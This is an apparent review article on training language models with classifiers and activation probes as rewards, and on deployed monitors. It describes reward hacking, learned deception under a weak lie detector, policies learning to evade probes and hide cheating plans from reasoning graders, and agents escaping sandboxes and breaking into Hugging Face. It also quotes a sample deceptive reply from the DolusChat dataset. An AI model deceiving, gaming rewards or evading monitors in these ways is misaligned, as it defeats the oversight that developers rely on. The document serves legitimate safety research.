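How much an ensemble helps depends on how different its members are. In earlier experiments that *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews, combining members' scores cautiously substantially reduced over-optimisation, especially when labels were noisy. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately resisted over-optimisation better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But even in the more varied ensembles, all members shared some failures.

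That counts against heads on one frozen embedding, which share everything except the last step. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of linear heads were less effective against reward hacking than ensembles that also adapted the language model's inner layers by adding small sets of weights.

Wolf and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models from successive rounds. When each model had 70 million parameters, averaging their scores was not significantly better than using the newest model alone. With 160 million, both averaging and worst-case optimisation did much better, and by the fourth round they came close to a single reward model trained on all the labels. An ensemble has to run several reward models for every reply, so when the models are small, the same effort is probably better put into labels.

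### Limits on distance and on reward

A KL penalty should keep the policy near text that the classifier can score reliably, but only if the penalty is large enough. Wolf and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.0001. At 200 nats, where the first round collapsed, the penalty took only 0.02 points off the reward, so it can hardly have restrained the policy. A hard limit somewhat below 200 nats, or stopping training there, would have prevented the collapse in that setting, but nobody could have known that number in advance without the true scores.

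A strong penalty keeps the policy near its starting model even where moving away would be an improvement. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) argues that the penalty significantly reduces reward hacking but also restricts what the policy can learn and can lead to worse results overall.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) limits the reward instead of the distance. Its reward is the Bradley–Terry probability that a reply is better than a reference reply to the same prompt, σ(r − r_ref). Preference pairs determine r only up to an added constant, and subtracting the reference score cancels that constant. The sigmoid also bounds the reward, as Kwa and colleagues advise, and the paper credits the bound with making training more stable. But if a reply is only as good as the reference and the classifier scores it two points too high, it still gets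 a reward of 0.88 instead of 0.5.

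## Experiments that train on readouts of a model's own activations

The external classifiers in the previous section score only text. A probe reads a language model's activations, which can contain information that is missing from the text. For example, the sentence "the last train leaves at 11:40" is the same whether the model found the time in its prompt, guessed it, or contradicted a timetable in the prompt, but the activations may differ.

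In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) compared judging responses by a model's activations with asking the model for its opinion. They had Gemma-3-12B-IT, Google's open 12-billion-parameter model, write up to 256 responses to each of its own factual mistakes. They then chose the best response either with probes on Gemma's activations or by asking Gemma to grade the responses from 1 to 10. With 256 candidates, the responses chosen with probes successfully dealt with the mistake nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about response quality that its grades didn't reflect. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on labels from a stronger model with web search, while Gemma had no such training as a grader.

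### Frozen copies and live readers

A developer who uses a probe's score as a reward has to decide which network the probe reads. One option is a frozen copy of the starting model. The policy writes a reply, the copy processes the same text, and the probe scores the copy's activations. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses this design to train a model that writes practice tasks. It explains that the reward then depends only on the text, so the policy can't raise it by shifting the activations that the probe reads. A probe on a frozen copy is in effect an external classifier with the starting model as its encoder, so it can still overrate some texts.

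The other option is to read the policy itself while it trains. This saves running a second model, but the score of a given text can change as the policy's weights change. The developer then also has to decide whether gradients pass through the probe. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, show what depends on this. If the penalty on a reply y is its probe score q, and the policy writes y with probability π(y), the gradient of the average penalty is

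∇E[q] = E[q · ∇log π(y)] + E[∇q]

The term with log π(y) changes how often the policy writes each reply. The term ∇q changes the score that a given reply gets, and it is zero when the probe reads a frozen copy. When the probe reads the policy being trained, the developer can remove ∇q by treating each score as a fixed number during the update. The activations that the probe reads still change, because the remaining term updates the policy's weights. A policy can learn to satisfy a probe without behaving as the developer intended.

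Fel and colleagues report evidence on both choices. When they used reinforcement learning to make a model less harmful, a probe on a frozen copy of the model led to less harm at the same level of usefulness than probes that they kept updating on the policy. The trained policy also remained easier to monitor. In separate experiments on reward hacking, passing gradients through the probe's score still suppressed the hacking but made the original probe substantially less accurate. Fitting a new linear probe restored the accuracy. Without those gradients, the original probe remained largely reliable. A developer who wants to monitor a model with the probe used to train it therefore has a good reason to block the gradients, but should still plan to refit the probe on fresh labels.

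Probes on frozen models can be very cheap to train. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward probe trained on 3,766 labels from GPT-4o that cost about $2.43. But *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* warns that a probe may classify held-out examples accurately and still give almost the same score to everything the current policy generates, which leaves the training algorithm with almost no signal about which outputs to reinforce.

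A frozen reader doesn't make the probe a good measure of the final results either. *Drop the Act* (2026) trains a model to reason more faithfully, using a probe that estimates whether each step is "performative" (roughly, for show). The probe has AUROCs between 0.924 and 0.991 on held-out data from four domains, but the paper's performativity ratio comes from the same probe, so a fall in that ratio can't show on its own that the reasoning became more faithful. Liu and colleagues' SENSEI experiments had the same weakness until people rated the texts.

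### A lie detector in the labelling step

In SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), Cundy and Gleave use a probe less directly, as a lie detector that helps label preference pairs. The policy never receives the detector's score. Cheap labellers may prefer a plausible lie to the truth, while expensive ones can recognise the lie. To save money on oversight, SOLiD sends only the replies that the detector flags to the expensive labellers and leaves the rest to the cheap ones.

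DolusChat is a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example has a system prompt containing several facts, a user's question, and two replies, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, a company's chief financial officer asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened with its recommendations. The system prompt includes the fact that the app had shown age-inappropriate content to children. The truthful reply admits this, and the deceptive one denies it and mentions a rise in usage. A reply counts as deceptive only if the context directly contradicts it.

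The detector is a logistic regression on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which Cundy and Gleave trained on 5% of the examples. For the remaining examples they simulated the labellers. A lie that the detector misses gets a reward of 2, the truth gets 1, and a detected lie gets −1. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these numbers into choices. An undetected lie beats the truth with probability σ(2 − 1), or 73%, and a detected lie does so with probability σ(−1 − 1), or 12%. (Their paper gives 5% for detected lies, but 12% follows from its formula.)

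These labels favour lying whenever the detector fails. If the detector catches a share t of all lies, the average lie earns 2 − 3t, which is less than the truth earns when t is above 1/3. At a true positive rate of 70%, the average lie earns −0.1.

Cundy and Gleave then trained policies in two ways. DPO used the labelled pairs directly. For reinforcement learning, they first trained a reward model on the pairs and then used GRPO, an algorithm in which the policy writes several replies to each prompt (eight in this case) and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. The table shows three of the trained policies, each tested on 100 prompts, and the original model:

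| Training method | True positive rate during labelling | Deceptive replies |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of deceptive replies jumped to over 85% once the true positive rate fell below about 75%. At that rate, a random lie still gets much less reward on average than the truth, so the average reward for lying poorly predicts what the policy will learn. With DPO, deception rose gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic true positive rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to GRPO's greater exploration.

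The turning point for GRPO is uncertain. An appendix puts it at about 60% for the ordinary reward model and about 75% for a stronger one trained directly on the rewards of 2, 1 and −1. The stronger reward model therefore required a better detector. This makes sense because the labels reward undetected lies, and a more accurate reward model learns that preference more faithfully.

The KL penalty had a large effect when the detector's true positive rate was about 70%. Roughly 90% of replies were undetected lies when the penalty's coefficient β was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as β increased. At a true positive rate of about 91%, the strength of the penalty mattered much less. Either a high detection rate or a strong penalty could therefore produce a mostly honest policy. The penalty helps here because the starting model is fairly honest. DPO's results hardly changed with β.

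The lower deception rates in these experiments, 8% and 15%, may partly reflect labeling errors, because GPT-4o labeled which replies were deceptive and agreed with human labels 91% of the time. Those errors can't explain the difference between 8% and 93%.

It is less clear that the detector saved money in this experiment. Half of the replies are lies, so a detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% needs about 54,600 expensive labels for 120,000 replies, including the labels to train it. If the developer spent the same number on random checks, an average lie would earn 0.64 by Cundy and Gleave's formula, which is still less than the truth. (Their paper prints −0.29, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

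The detector becomes much more useful when lies are rare. If 1% of the 120,000 replies were lies, it would flag about 2,150 replies and catch 80% of the lies. The same number of random checks would catch under 2% of them. These figures leave out the work of finding enough lies to train the detector, which also grows as lies become rarer.

### Larger models and unfamiliar data

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion. It used a variant of GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep the divergence near 0.15. A fixed penalty would have let models of different sizes diverge by different amounts, making them hard to compare.

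Their main measure is undetected deception, the share of replies that are deceptive and that the detector doesn't flag. With a true positive rate of 99% during labelling, undetected deception fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The decline with size was statistically robust at true positive rates of 80% and above, but the team ran few experiments on the 405-billion-parameter model.

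Hollinsworth and colleagues always evaluated the policies with a stricter threshold than the one used for labelling, flagging a reply only if its score was above 0.999. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, about 80% of lies scored above that threshold. Some of the 14% might therefore have been caught at the labelling threshold, which could partly explain why the rate is that high with a detector that catches 99% of lies.

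The detector probably doesn't account for all of the improvement with scale. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a regression to separate two influences on the final policy, namely how deceptive the model was before reinforcement learning and how strongly the reward model preferred undetected lies. In 12 of 14 groups of experiments, the two effects did not clearly differ in size. Larger models were more honest before reinforcement learning, which helped to offset the reward models' improvement at learning the cheap labellers' preference for lies.

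The divergence limit also restricted how deceptive the policies could become. If 0.15 nats is the divergence over whole replies, a model that starts by lying in 20% of its replies can't end up lying in more than about 44%. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that very aggressive reinforcement learning may exceed 0.15 nats, so their results may not carry over to it.

The method was much more fragile when the detector's training data differed from the data it had to label. Hollinsworth and colleagues report these false positive rates on DolusChat at a true positive rate of 90%:

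| Detector's training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK (replies under pressure to lie) | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| Simple true and false statements | 14% | not given |

A detector trained on replies from other models, when set to high true positive rates, flagged more than half of the truthful replies that an 8-billion-parameter model had written. Matching the detector's training data to that model's own text mostly solved this.

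The false alarms mainly raised labelling costs. Policies trained with the MASK detectors were about as honest as those trained with the DolusChat detector, particularly at high true positive rates and in larger models. But if the detector flags half of all truthful replies, the developer has to pay expensive labellers to review them.

A cheaper variant, SOLiD-Defer, rejects every flagged reply without review. At true positive rates of 90% or more, its rate of undetected deception was roughly 10% to 20%, about the same as the full method's. The rate stayed low even when the false positive rate was near 50%. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't measure the effect on the model's other abilities, so they could have missed harm from rejecting so many good replies. Cundy and Gleave's first tests of this variant were less encouraging, and one policy with a true positive rate of 95% lied much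 more often than expected.

DolusChat isn't the best test of whether activations provide information that the text doesn't. All its lies contradict facts in the prompt, and Hollinsworth and colleagues say monitors that read the conversation can easily spot them and will outperform probes. A probe should have its greatest advantage when the conversation lacks the information needed to identify the lie. They leave that case to future work.

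### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Prasad and colleagues use probes directly as rewards. Their target is hallucination, where a model states something false as if it were a fact. In one of their examples, Gemma writes that the actress Grace Kelly put on plays at her family's estate, "Kylemore Manor", which didn't exist. Four probes divide the work:

1. The localisation probe finds spans of text that make a checkable claim, such as the name of the estate.
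2. The classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false. If this exceeds 0.7, the system shows the claim to the policy again in a separate context.
3. The policy chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short explanation.
4. A retraction probe or a correction probe scores the explanation, depending on the policy's choice.

To train the probes, the team had Gemma answer questions from a set of about 20,000 on topics such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, checked the claims with web search and graded retractions and corrections. The classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94, and both reward probes had 0.88.

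During training, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The same copy rated each explanation for legibility and for staying on topic, and the reward was the probe's score multiplied by both ratings. For example, an explanation with a probe score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.45 if its legibility is 0.5 and it is fully on topic. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the team added a constraint with a target of 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. They trained the policy for 360 steps.

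### How much of the improvement came from training

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. This figure describes the trained policy with the detection and correction harness running, and with the reward probes choosing the best of 32 explanations for each flagged claim. The trained policy alone produced only 10% fewer:

| System | Reduction in hallucinations |
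|---|---|
| Trained policy, no harness | 10% |
| Original Gemma with the harness | about 31% |
| Trained policy, corrections stored outside the text | 31% |
| Trained policy with the full harness, best of 32 | 58% |

Prasad and colleagues attribute 10 of the 58 percentage points to the trained policy, 35 to inserting corrections into the text as the policy writes, and 13 to the corrections themselves. The 35 points arise because the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of its answer after a correction is inserted. The harness alone gives the original Gemma about 31 points, so training and best-of-32 selection together add about 27. Most of those 27 points come from training, since the result was only slightly worse without the selection. A developer who releases the trained model without the harness should expect only the 10% reduction.

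The trained policy made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so that 10% doesn't come from saying less. Gemini rated the trained policy's answer better in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons, practically a tie. Most standard benchmark scores barely changed, though accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

The harness detected only 56% of the trained policy's hallucinations, and about 85% of its detections were correct. With 32 explanations to choose from, the policy corrected 22% of the detected hallucinations, properly retracted 36%, and failed to resolve the other 42%.

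The team estimates that grading the first 300 steps of training with Gemini would have cost about $344,000, about 90 times the roughly $3,800 cost of computing the rewards with probes. However, training the probes also requires labels from Gemini.

The experiment gives some evidence that training didn't undermine the reward probes. Selecting explanations with the probes worked about equally well whether the probes ran on activations from the original Gemma or from the trained policy. This comparison used only one training run, and Prasad and colleagues concede that longer optimisation could change the result. They also used Gemini both to label the probes' training data and to judge the final answers. If Gemini wrongly accepts some kinds of false claims, the probes can learn that error and the evaluation won't detect it. They checked labels by hand to reduce this risk.

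### Penalties for sycophancy

Before these larger experiments, according to Cundy and Gleave, Papadatos and Freedman's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reduced sycophancy by adding a probe trained on labelled sycophancy to a best-of-n setup. For example, suppose a flattering reply has a reward of 1.0 and a sycophancy score of 0.8, and a franker reply has 0.9 and 0.1. Subtracting half the sycophancy score from the reward gives totals of 0.6 and 0.85, so the system picks the franker reply. Success with best-of-n is only weak evidence about what would happen in reinforcement learning.

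Fel and colleagues study a harder case, in which the training data contain hardly any visible sycophancy. The open model OLMo 3 becomes more sycophantic during DPO, but a language-model judge found sycophancy in less than 1% of the preference pairs, and it was more common in the rejected replies than in the preferred ones. Most of the preferred replies came from Qwen3-32B and most of the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. In tests, the larger Qwen model was more than ten times as sycophantic as the smaller one. They suspect that OLMo learns from the general differences between the two models' replies, even when no single reply is sycophantic.

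When the team removed from such data 30,000 pairs that activated a sycophancy probe, sycophancy fell only slightly. Penalising sycophancy in the reward for individual examples did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduced sycophancy only by making the model learn less from DPO in general.

They had more success with a penalty on how much the model's preference depends on sycophancy. They first found a sycophancy direction **v**, the scaled difference between the average activations for sycophantic and other replies. Let s be the margin by which the policy prefers one reply to the other, and **z** the activation at the chosen layer. The penalty is

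λ · E[((∇s·v)(z·v))²]

Here ∇s·v measures how fast the margin changes as the activation moves along the sycophancy direction, and z·v measures how far the activation extends along it. If the margin rises by 0.5 per unit and the activation extends 2 units, their product is 1 and the penalty is λ. If the margin doesn't depend on the direction, the penalty is zero, even if the model represents sycophancy clearly. The penalty therefore suits sycophancy well, because a model has to detect flattery to avoid it.

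To measure sycophancy, the team asked a factual multiple-choice question, told the model its answer was wrong, and recorded how often it changed the answer. With the penalty, OLMo 3 7B kept nearly the same sycophancy rate as before DPO and gained almost all of DPO's usual benchmark improvement. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Other versions of the penalty, which measured the dependence differently, failed in this setting.

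Gradients do pass through the activations here, and the original direction became a somewhat worse detector of sycophancy, with its AUROC falling from 0.981 to 0.931. A newly fitted linear probe still separated the test examples perfectly throughout training. The behavioural test covers only one form of sycophancy, giving in when a user objects to a factual answer. It doesn't show whether the model also flatters people less about their essays or business plans.

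### When a plain penalty failed

The least encouraging evidence comes from a small model, Qwen3-4B. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained it on programming problems with a loophole that let it earn the full reward without solving them. They subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a probe on the model's activations flagged a reply. They had trained the probe on other data and set its threshold for a 5% false positive rate.

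The experiment used ten random seeds, and most runs still ended in reward hacking, defined as more hacked replies than correct ones or a collapse in reply quality. On average, the trained models also solved slightly fewer problems than the untrained model once the loophole was closed. Using a large language model as a judge didn't prevent hacking in most runs either, so the failure isn't specific to probes.

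For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed hacking as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. A policy can learn to exploit a real classifier's consistent mistakes, but not random ones. Accuracy on a fixed test set counts both kinds of mistake equally, so it was a poor guide to how well a monitor would work during training.

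A monitor's random mistakes can make hacking worthwhile if they are frequent enough. Wong and colleagues calculate that with a 90% accurate monitor, a hacked reply earns 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt earns about 1.25. These figures fit a reward of 3.5 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that runs but fails them, a 35% success rate for honest attempts and a penalty of 3 for every flagged reply. Under these values, hacking earns more than an honest attempt once the monitor's accuracy falls below 82.5%.

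A more specific probe did much better. Wong and colleagues trained it on replies from three earlier runs in which the model, without a monitor, had learned to hack. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, none ended in hacking, and the probe also suppressed hacking in seven runs with new seeds. To build such a probe, a developer first has to let a model learn the bad behaviour and label examples of it. In two other tasks, on sycophancy in medical advice and false claims in biographies, some redesigned monitors brought reward hacking back to its level before training.

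These results cover only a simple penalty on one model with 4 billion parameters, so they don't show that every probe reward will fail. The experiments also differ in what the rest of the reward encourages. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, a successful hack could receive seven times the reward of a failed honest attempt, and Cundy and Gleave's labels gave an undetected lie twice the reward of the truth. Prasad and colleagues' reward offered no comparable bonus for false claims, so their policy had less to gain from the probes' mistakes.

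A developer can try to overcome a conflicting incentive with a larger penalty. Hollinsworth and colleagues review earlier work in which a deception probe placed directly in the reward could fail in the same way, but a strong enough KL penalty or a heavier weight on the probe prevented this failure. Wong and colleagues, however, found that stronger interventions suppressed more hacking but also made the monitor's score a larger part of the reward and increased the risk that the policy would learn to avoid detection.

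## Classifiers in deployed systems and what developers keep out of training

A deployed filter doesn't change the model's weights, so the model doesn't learn the classifier's weaknesses from it. Anthropic and OpenAI both run large monitoring systems that use probes this way.

### Anthropic's filter for weapons questions

Anthropic built Constitutional Classifiers++ to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models write harmful and harmless training examples for the classifiers based on a constitution, a document that sets out permitted and restricted kinds of content. If the policy changes, Anthropic still has to retrain the classifiers, but it can generate new examples from the revised document instead of collecting new human labels.

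The version that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5 works in three steps:

1. A linear probe reads the model's activations at every token as it writes. A moving average smooths the scores, so one odd token doesn't trigger an alarm.
2. If the smoothed score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned copy of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's total plus 0.45 times the classifier's total.

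Higher totals indicate a higher probability of harm. If the probe's total is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the final score is −0.25, a 44% probability of harm, so a low classifier total can outweigh a high probe total. Combining a probe with a classifier helps because their errors overlap less than those of two separate classifiers.

The probe has to score each token before it has seen the rest of the exchange, but the training labels describe whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may start with several innocent sentences, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for calling them innocent. Anthropic therefore weights the loss at each position in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the smoothed total and τ sets how strongly high totals dominate. This weighting suits a filter in which a single flag ends the reply. If a harmful exchange has totals of −4, −4 and 2 at three positions, the average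 loss is 2.72 without the weights and 0.15 with them at τ = 1. If the exchange is harmless, the same totals give a loss of 0.72 without the weights and 2.12 with them, because the one false alarm gets nearly all the weight.

Anthropic ran the system on Sonnet 4.5's real traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which scores traffic without acting on the scores. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Blocking everything the probe sent on would have caused about 110 times as many refusals.

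| System | Computation, relative to the previous generation | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues reported the 0.05% refusal rate and a 40-fold saving in compute in January 2026, and their abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives the same figures. The saving is relative to the single classifier in the second row, which uses about 50% more compute than Anthropic's previous system. The saving over that older system is about 29-fold. The system that uses the least compute also refuses slightly more traffic than the two above it.

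Even if every refusal were a mistake, the system would refuse only about one acceptable exchange in 2,000. That is far below the 1% false positive rate in the earlier examples, where false flags far outnumbered correct ones. But scientists may be refused more often than average, since the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If biology made up 1% of traffic and accounted for all the refusals, 5% of biology exchanges would be refused.

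The true positive rate can't be measured from ordinary traffic, because nobody labels the exchanges that the system lets through. Anthropic also measured and reported these figures itself. And weapons are a narrow target, with a written list of what is restricted. Success in filtering weapons content is weak evidence that a probe could filter for honesty, where the same sentence may be true in one conversation and misleading in another.

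### Why the probe costs almost nothing

The probe uses activations that the model already computes, so the only extra work is a weighted sum. With 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, that takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters has to process the text from scratch, which takes about 8 billion operations per token, or about 21,000 times as many.

Anthropic had already tested how much this saving reduces accuracy. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes and separate classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The best probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. A classifier a quarter of the model's size did better, but classifiers that large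 are expensive. Screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traffic with Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds about 25% to the running cost.

The result depended on how the probe combined its scores across tokens. A probe that averaged activations over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest separate classifier, at 0.6% of the model's size. This is the dilution that Kramár and colleagues saw in long prompts. The better version computes a score s for each token and keeps a running average:

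a_t = 0.5·s_t + 0.5·a_{t−1}

The prompt's score is the highest value of a_t. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, where four consecutive harmful tokens each have a total of 3 and the rest each have a total of −4. Averaging the activations across the prompt gives a total of −3.97 and a probability of harm of 0.02. The running average reaches 0.89 by the fourth harmful token, while a single stray token with a total of 3 would have raised it only to 0.49.

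Retraining only the large model's last layer worked even better, roughly matching the classifier a quarter of the model's size. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this adds 4.25% to the model's computation, while the probe adds 0.1%, but both figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture secret.

The 2025 study also examined two-stage screening. If the first stage uses compute C₁, the second uses C₂, and a share f of harmless prompts reaches the second stage, the average compute is C₁ + f·C₂. For example, if a probe uses 0.1% of the model's compute, the second stage uses as much as the model itself, and f = 5%, the total is 5.1% of the model's compute. In the tests, using a probe as the first stage cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of performance. Some two-stage systems slightly outperformed the second-stage classifier alone, because the probe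 had already removed prompts that the classifier would have wrongly flagged.

The drawback is that the second stage never checks a harmful prompt that the probe misses. Some test prompts came from people trying to get past other safeguards, but none of those people knew about the probes. The comparison with a 2% classifier therefore covers only text that nobody had optimised against the probes or the classifier.

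### OpenAI's monitors for its own agents

Anthropic uses its filter to look for misuse by users, whereas OpenAI also uses probes to look for misconduct by its own models. OpenAI expanded this monitoring after agents in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes activation classifiers that check every sampled token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the whole system uses 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. If its probes need as little computation as Anthropic's, the investigators account for nearly all of that 20%.

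OpenAI gave more detail on October 29. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, the probes are the first of four layers, and OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, accepting false alarms as a result. A language model reviews what the probes flag, an investigating agent reconstructs the serious cases, and for sensitive work another automated check compares the transcript with network logs.

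OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends a random 5% of unflagged traffic to the second layer. This is a sensible way to estimate what the probes miss, which can't be estimated from a refusal rate. If the probes never flag some bad behavior, the sample has an even chance of including at least one instance after 14 occurrences, and a 90% chance after 45. If the behavior occurs only once, the sample has a 95% chance of missing it.

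OpenAI doesn't use the probes to filter its most sensitive work. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* reports that OpenAI sends frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal traffic from its coding agent Codex straight to the language-model reviewer. The stated reason is the sensitivity of the probes, which may mean that they flag too much of this traffic for filtering to save any work.

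When OpenAI replayed the July incident with its current monitors, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' first escape. In September, the monitors caught a real escape from a training environment within 15 minutes. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation of it has appeared. Neither result shows how much of the detection was due to the probes and how much to the reviewers behind them.

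### From filter to reward

A developer with a good filter might want to reuse its score as a reward, but the filter's record in production is little evidence of how well that would work. Anthropic's probe runs on a model whose weights stay fixed while it serves users, and the December traffic came from ordinary use of that finished model. A policy in training would have changing weights, and its outputs would not come from ordinary use of a finished model.

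The score is also a poor measure of quality among acceptable replies. Suppose a policy writes eight replies to a question about gardening and the filter passes them all. A pass-or-fail reward would be the same for all eight, so the policy would learn nothing from it. If the reward is instead the probe's raw total, the policy learns to prefer a reply at −6.4 to one at −6.1. That difference may reflect only the topic or style, because Anthropic's weighted loss nearly ignores positions where the probe is confident that a text is harmless.

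### Reasoning that graders should not see

Developers also have a reason to keep some evaluators out of training, even those that would make usable rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, says that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim and its guidelines as a start.

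The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports a guideline that automated graders shouldn't see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. This is meant to keep models from learning to evade monitors that read the reasoning. The guideline applies to training, so monitors can still read the reasoning as long as their verdicts don't become rewards.

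Suppose, for example, that cheating on a programming task earns 1 point and an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average. If a grader checks the reasoning and subtracts 1 point whenever the model writes that it plans to cheat, open cheating earns 0, honest work still earns 0.4, and cheating without mentioning it earns 1. Training will reinforce this last option if the model ever tries it. Now suppose that the grader checks only the finished code and catches 70% of cheating, with the same penalty. Cheating then earns 0.3 on average whether or not the reasoning mentions it, so honest work earns the most and hiding the plan brings no advantage.

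In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), training two models to reason about a written rule against scheming cut covert actions in tests from 13% to 0.4% for one and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the other. OpenAI says these results rely on its ability to read and trust the models' reasoning. These figures would be much less reassuring if the models had learned from a grader to make their reasoning look better.

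Keeping graders away from a model's reasoning doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative. OpenAI finds that its models' reasoning is generally easy to monitor today, but warns that agents may become able to reshape or obscure it when they know they are being monitored. So it also tests monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company runs these tests during training and before deployment.

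OpenAI's guideline is about written reasoning, but the argument extends naturally to probes on activations. Fel and colleagues' experiments support this extension only in part. If training makes a probe less accurate, a developer with fresh labels can refit it, but reasoning that a model has learned not to write down may be harder to recover.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic prefer a classifier that reuses the main model's computation but is otherwise separate from it. They argue that training the main model to do the safety classification itself could harm its other abilities, make the safeguard harder to patch and complicate an already complex training process. These engineering reasons for keeping the filter separate would hold even if no model ever learned to deceive one.

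### The case for training on evaluators

A filter can block a bad reply, but it doesn't make the model less likely to write another. Training can, and OpenAI is among those who argue for it. OpenAI uses Rule-Based Rewards partly because it considers human feedback inefficient for routine judgements. The September guidelines also say that developers should tune graders to penalise models that exploit their test environments. So OpenAI argues for training on some evaluators and withholding others, and the dispute is mostly over which signals to use in training and which to keep out.

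OpenAI researchers also report that good behaviour can spread beyond the situations that training rewards. During ordinary reinforcement learning, they included a small share of conversations meant to test traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the resulting model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered areas such as deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone improved results on deception, and harmful fine-tuning weakened the traits less easily than before.

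Improvement on 44 of 53 benchmarks is less decisive than it looks, because the count includes tiny gains alongside large ones and related benchmarks tend to rise together. But it is better evidence than a higher reward would have been, because the benchmarks were independent of the training data. Anyone who trains on one evaluator needs another to find out whether the training worked. Prasad and colleagues, who argue for using probes as rewards, also had a separate model check their policy's claims.

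Suppose that 100 of a policy's 1,000 replies violate a principle and a monitor catches 90 of them. The policy is then trained with a penalty for each flag, and afterwards the monitor catches none. The policy may have stopped committing the violations that the monitor can detect, leaving 10 that it misses. Or it may have switched to kinds that the monitor misses, so that there are still 100. A second monitor that was not used in training and catches 80% of both kinds would flag 8 replies in the first case and 80 in the second.

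The second monitor can distinguish the two cases only if it doesn't miss the same inputs as the first. Another head on the same embedding would probably miss many of them. A probe and a separate language model are a better pair, judging by how little their errors overlapped in Anthropic's system.

The developer's decisions can also let a withheld monitor influence training. Suppose that a flawed training recipe has a 10% chance of producing a model that the monitor passes by mistake. A developer who reruns the recipe until a model passes has a 65% chance of getting such a model within ten attempts, even though no grader used the monitor's score. The developer can avoid this by using the monitor's alarm to find and fix the fault. After the escape in September, for instance, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened their containment.
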